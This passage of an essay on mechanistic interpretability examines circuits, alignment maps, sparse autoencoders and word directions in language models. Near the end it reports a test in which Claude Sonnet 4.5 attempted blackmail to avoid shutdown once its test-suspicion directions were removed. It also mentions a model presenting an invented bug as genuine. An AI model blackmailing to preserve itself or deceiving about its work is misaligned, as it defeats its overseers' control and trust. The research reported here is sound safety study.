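| From circuits to interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| From algorithms to mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The first row is also an undercount, because the researchers tried only fairly sparse circuits and didn't allow a gate to span several neurons.

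Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each function. The number fell as they went from one function to four, but adding a fifth and sixth made no statistically significant difference. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. They even found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

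They also checked a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of images. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They couldn't list every circuit in the whole network, so they treated the small final layers as a separate network and fed it the activations that the images produced. They found 3,209 valid circuits in it. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that realistic data doesn't remove the problem, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was again tiny.

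Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from these networks and may not have the same problem. They think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

There is some reason to expect the problem of multiple explanations to persist. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some different sets must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in the sum won't change it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

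However, two circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model copies a word that appeared earlier, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers' tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. They conclude that the search procedure samples from a class of interchangeable circuits.

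That conclusion may not apply to other tasks or methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and reported circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Counting circuits can't settle how many mechanisms a network has because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, anyone can produce a new faithful circuit by adding a variable that does nothing.

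### A map that can match anything

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must decide where in the network to look for a variable. The variable may be spread across several neurons, so they first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of values. They replace one of the new values and then apply the map in reverse to get activations that the network can continue from. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

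*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function. Both XOR formulas would then have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, as would any other formula that computes XOR.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. If so, each layer still contains all the information about the input. For XOR, the four inputs would give four different states, and the map could be a table that lists the values of "*A* only" and "*B* only" for each state. The proof doesn't apply to the invented network above because two of its inputs share a state.

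The map must also work in reverse. If a researcher combines "*A* only" from one input with "*B* only" from another, the reverse map has to supply a state from which the network gives the answer that the formula predicts. A second assumption, that every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer, guarantees that such a state exists. The table and the choice of states carry out the formula's computation, and the network contributes little more than distinct states and a way of turning them into outputs.

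These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can; that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order; and that it performs the task correctly.

The last assumption excludes untrained networks from the theorem, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing between two names in sentences like those that Wang and colleagues used with GPT-2 small. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task at all. One model began to learn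 the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the complex map was almost perfectly accurate both before and after that.

Some algorithms still failed in practice. In another task, an algorithm that copied its first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex map was not powerful enough. The match also largely disappeared when the test sentences contained names that the map had not been trained on. The map had apparently learned about particular names, which is a good reason to require success on new inputs before concluding that the network implements the algorithm.

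### What linear maps restore

When the same experiment used linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A linear map is too limited to store a table of answers, so its success depends more on how the network has arranged the information.

But this restores the test only for someone who already has reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. Some networks appear to encode information in other ways, which a linear map would miss, but a map that is too powerful can seem to find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Comparing the match with one from an untrained network helps to detect an overly powerful map, but it doesn't show which map is right.

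Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for an absurd mechanism in a small language model, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't write like this, but it has one direction in its activations that separates male from female subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can combine the two, so that replacing a male subject's value with a female subject's also pushes the model towards a plural verb. The intervention then has the effect we would expect if the model used gender to choose the verb.

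The same thing happened with a mechanism that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a linear map that seemed to locate this carried digit in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Changing the value raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add.

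They prove that such false features exist under fairly mild conditions for linear maps, and under stricter ones for pure rotations. In their experiments, rotations were much less successful at producing them. They also found a warning sign in both false cases, where the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. The two directions lined up for a feature that the model probably does use, whether the subject is singular or plural.

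### Asking more of an explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can be used to choose between the explanations they found, and suggest stricter forms of causal abstraction. Interchange-intervention accuracy tests only the parts of the network that an explanation mentions. A stricter test would require the explanation to account for every state of the network and to show that any part it leaves out has no relevant effect.

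This requirement would have helped with the carried digit. An explanation that says the model adds by using the two dimensions the map found would have to account for why the model adds almost as well without them. Like the completeness criterion for circuits, the requirement would also rule out an explanation that mentions only one of two sufficient pathways.

Requiring one explanation to cover several tasks is another way to exclude rival explanations. In the experiments with logic gates, this requirement reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained. Those explanations still described one task at a time. A researcher could also require each neuron to keep the same label across tasks. For example, a neuron labelled "at least one" in the explanation of XOR would need to have that label in the explanation of every other function that uses the neuron.

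Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, what researchers can identify in a network depends on what they can do to it. This is encouraging, because researchers can do almost anything to a network. But Stanford's worry still applies, because a stricter test can eliminate only the explanations that someone tries. Researchers could list 56 formulas for XOR, but they have no such list of the ways a language model might write a poem.

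### The case against one true decomposition

Pluralists reply that science doesn't need a unique explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition", a natural division into parts that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. They find this assumption in phrases such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints".

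Williams and colleagues start from biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An explanation of how an animal finds food might treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step. Another might explain how the cell fires by describing the channels that let ions through its membrane. Both accounts describe mechanisms. Smaller parts don't make the second more real, and it may be useless to someone who wants to know why the animal turned left. Williams and colleagues conclude that the right level depends largely on the researcher's aims. Controlling a network's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may each require dividing the network into different parts.

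They apply this to feature splitting, which happens when a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, a "punctuation" feature might split into "comma" and "full stop". Researchers often see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. For a pluralist, there may be nothing to fix, since a network can respond to punctuation in general and to commas in particular. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

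Some decompositions are still better than others. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a standard that accepts more than one description but not every description. Its main example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule for individual squares determines everything that happens, much as a network's weights determine its behaviour. But a person who recognises gliders can predict much of what will happen without applying the rule to every square.

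Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description more compact than a list of every item, even if that description makes some mistakes. He therefore thought two people could find different patterns in the same data, one preferring a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both could make good predictions, even though the predictions sometimes differed, and there might be no deeper fact that made one pattern the real one.

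Dennett's standard also explains what is wrong with the unrestricted alignment maps. A map that contains a table of answers doesn't make the network's behaviour any easier to describe, because the table would have to be part of the description.

### Explanations that contradict each other

The argument from levels doesn't directly answer Méloux and colleagues, who anticipated it by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying the network. With those fixed, they count two explanations as incompatible if the two describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. None of the rival explanations they counted differ because they describe the network at different levels, as descriptions of cells and molecules do.

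However, explanations can be incompatible in this sense without contradicting each other. Suppose the first layer of a network computes "at least one" and "not both", and also copies *A*. The second layer combines these to compute "*A* only" and "*B* only", and the output is 1 if either is 1. The first XOR formula matches the first layer, the second formula matches the second layer, and both have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues would count two algorithms. Both are correct, because the network computes the values in the first formula and then the values in the second. Each formula leaves out a step.

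Explanations that differ only by swapping every value for its opposite don't contradict each other either, just as Quine's two versions of physics don't. Méloux and colleagues themselves leave out such relabellings when they count interpretations of circuits.

Other pairs of explanations do conflict. If one implies that removing a neuron will destroy the behaviour and another implies that it won't, they can't both be right. Pluralism gives no reason to accept both, and a researcher can remove the neuron to find out which is wrong. Dennett's view allows people to keep using two imperfect explanations that make different predictions, if each is right often enough to justify its length, but it doesn't make both predictions true where they differ.

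The case is harder when two explanations agree about every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms and predict the same results. In physics, a realist can suspect that one theory is right about something nobody can observe. That is less plausible for a neural network, since we can observe all its weights and activations. If two explanations agree about the effect of every change to them, there seems to be nothing that one could get right and the other wrong, except perhaps what the activations represent. So a realist can reasonably treat them as one explanation in two notations. This is the weaker form of the uniqueness claim about ur-explanations, and the results on XOR don't refute it.

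Alignment maps complicate this. Suppose the first XOR formula fits a network under a linear map, and the second fits only under a much more elaborate one. The two explanations may predict the same result for every change to the activations, but they differ on which changes count as changing "*A* only". More interchange interventions can't settle that, because each explanation passes the ones that its own map defines. Evidence could settle it by showing whether, when nobody is intervening, later layers use "*A* only" in the form that the elaborate map describes. Without such evidence, a researcher can claim only that the network follows the formula under a certain kind of map.

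## Evidence on whether the features found in language models are real

Most explanations of language models start from the features that a method such as a sparse autoencoder outputs. If the method creates those features rather than finding them in the model, the explanations built from them are doubtful too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes a language model's activations *x* and produces a longer list *z*, which gives a strength for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results to get *x*′, a reconstruction of *x*. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, give one common formula for the quantity that training reduces:

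*L* = ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zᵢ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term grows with the total strength of the entries, so it pushes most strengths to zero. *λ* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A popular alternative drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input.

Training produces numbered entries without names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the entry strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. A language model then uses the label to guess which other texts will activate the entry, and the label's score is the share of correct guesses. The score depends on which texts the researchers choose. For example, the label "animals" may separate the texts that activate the entry most from random ones even if the entry responds mainly to dogs.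 Peng and colleagues report that there is no agreed procedure.

Neither the training formula nor the label's score depends on what the language model does with the activations, so an autoencoder can do well on both without finding anything the model uses.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis is that the entries of a good enough dictionary are the units the network computes with, and that each has a single meaning people can understand. A complete dictionary would then describe the whole computation, and someone could check a model for dangerous features by going through it. A much weaker claim is that the entries are useful descriptions of the activations. Most of the evidence bears on an intermediate position, that some entries match variables the network uses, whether or not all of them do or a complete list is possible.

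There are good reasons, apart from experiments, to doubt the strong hypothesis. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might do something similar. The texts that activate the counter wouldn't reveal its purpose, because its meaning comes from its role in the procedure. A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. Dennett argued in *Styles of Mental Representation* that a system can act on such knowledge. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search favoured it, and record the choice without recording a reason.

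Even a real feature may leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. If we find a feature for Arabic text in a model, we know how the model represents that a text is Arabic, but not whether it detects this from the alphabet or the grammar.

A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions, and every object has one colour and one shape. Compare two dictionaries whose entries all have a length of 1. The first has an entry for each colour and shape, so it represents a red triangle as "red" plus "triangle", each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. The second has an entry for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only "red triangle", with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower total strength and therefore a lower penalty, even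 though the network never uses "red triangle" as a unit.

### Steering and removing entries

The best-known evidence that these features are real comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output in a way that fits its label. But its activation never gets that high without intervention, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

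*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a more informative test. The researchers trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On biographies balanced by gender, the classifier was right only about 62% of the time. The researchers then inspected the entries it relied on and removed those that seemed to be about gender, which raised its accuracy to about 88%. They didn't use the balanced biographies to choose the entries, so their reading of the entries had correctly predicted the effect of removing them. This is good evidence that the entries carried information about gender that the classifier used, but not that they were the network's own units, since a different set of directions that covered gender might have worked equally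 well.

Simpler methods often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering models. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes that read the autoencoder's entries did no better than ordinary probes, as in most of Google DeepMind's tests. In the other, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried to make models mention chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than strengthening an autoencoder entry.

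These results are evidence against using the method for detection and steering, but they are hardly any evidence against features in general. An autoencoder's entries can't contain more information than the activations they came from, so a classifier that reads the activations has an advantage even if every entry is genuine. Prompting works well because developers train models to follow instructions.

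### Features in random networks

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). The labels for the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well too. Both results held across layers and model sizes.

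Text already contains patterns that a sparse dictionary can pick up, and a random network passes many of them on, as the dead-salmon experiments with BERT showed. A dictionary entry that responds only to the word "Paris", for example, is easy to label but requires no learned computation. A high label score is therefore very weak evidence that a model has learned the feature. Heap and colleagues' result undermines the use of label scores to test features, but it leaves open whether trained models have features of their own, since a trained model could have many that a random one lacks, such as a feature for sarcasm, and still get a similar average score.

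In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with partly randomised ones on real language models. They kept one part of each randomised autoencoder tied to random values, either the directions of the dictionary's entries or the pattern of when the entries are active, and trained the rest.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Best results with a partly random one |
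|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing entries | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on steering, because a successful edit doesn't show that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. Since the activations were known to contain those features, the failure was due entirely to the method. This result doesn't establish the recovery rate for language models, whose features may be easier or harder to find.

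### Dictionaries that disagree

If sparse autoencoders found a network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights. On one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total feature strength agreed more than those that keep only the *k* strongest features.

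The other 70% could still be real. If a layer had about 437,000 real features and each dictionary contained a random 131,000 of them, two dictionaries would also share 30%. Actual dictionaries aren't random samples, since common features are easier to learn than rare ones, but the calculation shows that two dictionaries can disagree this much even if every entry in both is real. Paulo and Belrose's result does mean that none of these dictionaries can be treated as the complete list. It also means that finding an entry once is weak evidence, and a cautious researcher would first check whether it reappears when training starts from different random numbers.

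A larger dictionary doesn't give a settled list either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from large dictionaries into small ones. Some of the entries improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a first, to see whether the entries had parts. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so a large dictionary may contain compounds, as in the example of the red triangle.

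This is strong evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders find a unique list of basic units. It counts against the reality of features in general only if features must be indivisible. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues never required that. A model could plausibly use "Einstein" as a unit in one task and "scientist" in another.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues respond that in the evaluations where sparse autoencoders did badly, researchers had already chosen the concept they wanted to detect or strengthen. They think sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts nobody had thought of, because they produce a long list of precise candidates. In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how much attention a headline got, and labelled them. This produced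 more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for suggestions or looking for common phrases. Another group used a similar method to compare two versions of a language model and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would".

An unreliable entry does less harm in this kind of work because researchers can check the hypothesis it suggests. For example, if an entry suggests that headlines about protests get more attention, researchers can test whether those headlines get more clicks.

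That is a good defence of the method's usefulness, but not of the reality of its entries. Counting clicks tests a claim about readers, which may be true whatever the entry represents inside the network. Testing a hypothesis about the network itself requires an experiment on the network. Peng and colleagues' other main example includes one. Entries from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder suggested that a language model chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line, and the researchers then tested this by intervening on the model. The dictionary helped them decide where to look, but most of the evidence came from the intervention. Given Korznikov and colleagues' results, we also can't conclude that a dictionary's directions are right just because it leads to good hypotheses.

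### Directions for words a model might say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence about features that they had found without a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. They measured how a tiny change to the activations *h* at a middle layer and position *t* would change the final layer, both at *t* and at every later position *t*′, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

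*J* = 𝔼 [∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)].

The model multiplies its final activations by a table of weights *W* to get a score for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Each row of *WJ* therefore gives a direction in the middle layer for one token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Each direction's name comes from its average effect on the output rather than from the texts that activate it.

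The researchers chose the direction for "spider" because it makes a model more likely to say "spider", so their more interesting experiments involve words that the model doesn't say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' "spider" and "ant" components and left everything else unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

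Swapping the unspoken words, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction simply included a bit of "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each unspoken concept by a different method, averaging the model's activations over prompts that imply it. They split each of these directions into a combination of up to 25 of their word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but they produced most of the effect in 90 further tests.

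| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held at their normal values | 6% |

This table partly addresses the worry that any large enough push will change the output. The remainder was much larger but had less effect, and most of that effect passed through the word directions.

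The method predicted the model's next word poorly. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from the middle layers. The tuned lens predicted the output best, but on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, removing its directions disturbed the model only about half as much as removing the other method's directions. A method can apparently predict the output well without capturing the steps that produce it.

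### Where the labels fail

A direction can be active during a task without the model using it for that task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another. When they replaced Spanish with French for a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French, and when they asked for an author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The "Spanish" direction was active to a similar degree in all these tasks. Whether the model uses the feature therefore depends on the task.

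In a related experiment, the model correctly broke lines of text at the required length without any number directions becoming active, and swapping numbers had no effect. The number directions became active and affected the answer only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. The model must represent line length in some other form, which this method doesn't detect.

The labels can also mislead. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, its directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were active. Within a few items, the directions for nearly all 80 animals on the list were active, including those it had not yet read. The researchers think that the model was representing the category with a collection of related words, so it would be wrong to conclude from the active "whale" direction that the model was representing a whale in particular.

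Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise, that some later readings make no sense to them, and that a concept that takes several words may not show up clearly. They also find that the word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. Since there are more word directions than dimensions, the same activations can be described as many different sums of these directions, and the researchers chose to limit each sum to about 25. Even if all these directions are real, they fall far short of the complete catalogue that the strong feature hypothesis predicts.

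The study gives some evidence that a minority of sparse-autoencoder entries are real. The researchers measured how strongly the next layer's neurons respond to different directions, and found that the word directions produced up to about ten times the response of random ones. They then ranked sparse-autoencoder entries by how closely they aligned with the word directions. The best-aligned 1% produced the strongest responses, which in some layers exceeded those to the word directions, while the bottom half produced little more response than random directions. Because the two methods find directions differently, their agreement on this small group is better evidence than a high label score. Entries outside the group may still be real, since many concern grammar and other routine details that the model may be able to use without putting them into words.

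### Have features passed Hacking's test?

Hacking counted electrons as real because physicists could use them to investigate something else. Strengthening a language model's Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't meet that standard, because it only shows that the feature has an effect. Marks and colleagues came closer when they used labelled features to find out why a classifier was making mistakes.

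The word directions have passed a version of the test. Opus 4.5 correctly answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and Gurnee and colleagues used the directions for 21, 42 and 49 to find when it computes each number. The direction for 21 reached the top of the list first, the one for 42 did so about 8% of the network's depth later, and the one for 49 only in the last layers. They then confirmed this order by patching activations, without relying on the word directions.

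The researchers also used the directions to search the model's weights for attention heads that copy those directions from one position to another. To test whether these heads mattered, they added a word's direction to the prompt's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. It named the word 54% of the time. Removing the top 1% of heads cut the rate to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. This confirmation is less independent because the test also uses the word directions.

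A third case is harder to interpret. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it never did so in 180 trials. The researchers then removed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, and it attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that the model had refrained partly because it suspected a test. But in another model, Opus 4.6, the "fake" direction was also active while the model invented a software bug and presented it as genuine. If the direction works the same way in Sonnet 4.5, removing it might also make the model less able to recognize its own dishonesty. Researchers need to know what else a feature does before they can use it as an instrument, and they know much less about what "fake" does than physicists know about what electrons do.

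Hacking's argument gives a reason to believe in some word directions, for the tasks in which researchers have used them successfully, but not in every labeled direction. When the researchers swapped countries, animals, months and numbers in 16 kinds of questions, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked well for countries but badly for numbers, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers in some other form.

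### Features that recur across models

Another argument that features are real is that different networks learn the same ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in two small language models trained from different random starting weights, and it was active on nearly the same text in both. Single neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five models that differed only in their random starting points and found that just 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues go much further, proposing that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

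A feature that recurs across networks and autoencoders isn't an accident of one network's starting weights or one autoencoder's training. But since an autoencoder can find interpretable features in a network with random weights, it could probably find some of the same features in two random networks given the same text. Researchers would therefore need to show that trained networks have more in common than random ones do. They would also need to intervene on the features, because two networks can both contain information that neither uses.

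Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing and have similar designs. This may be enough to explain why they learn similar features, so convergence would not show that the features match divisions that exist independently of us. People also notice the features they recognise, so a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars is less likely to become a famous example. Features that detect edges in images recur widely, but they are close to the best way of encoding any photograph, and we can't assume that features for dogs or honesty will recur as reliably.

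Even if different networks didn't converge on the same features, that wouldn't be a serious problem for explaining a single network. Two programs can sort the same list using different variables, and each program's variables are still real in that program.

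## Evidence from circuits found in language models

An explanation of a circuit has to cover what each part does and how the parts work together, so it includes more claims than an explanation of a feature, and more of them can be wrong. Researchers have retested one explanation of a language model circuit far more than any other. It describes how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence.

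### How GPT-2 small picks a name

After "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", the right name is "Anna". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They assigned this work to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. On the example sentence, the main groups work as follows:

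1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Tom" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by a detour. A previous-token head has already marked the word "had" as coming after "Tom", so the induction heads attend to "had".
2. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "Tom". They pass on what they find to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "Tom".
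3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

The two remaining groups are negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information some of these heads carry. For example, the heads in step 1 might pass on the repeated name or only its position. When the researchers patched in activations from sentences with altered position information, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. So these heads mainly pass on the name's position.

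The account also correctly predicted that, if the model discards repeated names, it should struggle when both names are repeated. In one test passage, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions Mary again, and the last sentence breaks off just before it says who received John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, but any mechanism that uses repetition would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found these passages without knowing the circuit.

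They also say they don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) contribute. The model can't do the task if researchers remove all the MLP layers after the first. The account is therefore what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, which is incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once. To their surprise, the preference for the right name dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like ordinary name movers, but two had mostly copied the wrong name.

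Wang and colleagues suggested that backups develop because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups to develop, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

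Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this effect on ordinary text in several model families. They measured how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word, then removed the head and compared the drop in the score with that amount. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes removing a head raised the score.

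Some of the repair happens without backup heads. Before a model computes its scores, it divides its final activations by a number proportional to their size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor makes the rest 2% larger. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step may account for about 30% of the repair.

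A small drop after ablation therefore doesn't show that a part does little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of compensation as overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. That term fits two active pathways. Philosophers use "pre-emption" for cases where a backup does nothing unless the main pathway fails. A gunman who kills someone still caused the death, even if a second gunman would have fired had the first missed. Similarly, an account that left out an idle backup could correctly explain why GPT-2 wrote "Anna" on a normal run, but it would wrongly predict what happens when someone removes the name movers.

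### Scores that depend on the test

The circuit's best-known score is 87%, the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains when the circuit runs alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score with other reasonable methods. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, the score rose. When they removed connections only at the word positions that the account specifies, the test closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

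The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. If we compare the totals, the circuit recovers 5 out of 5 points, or 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

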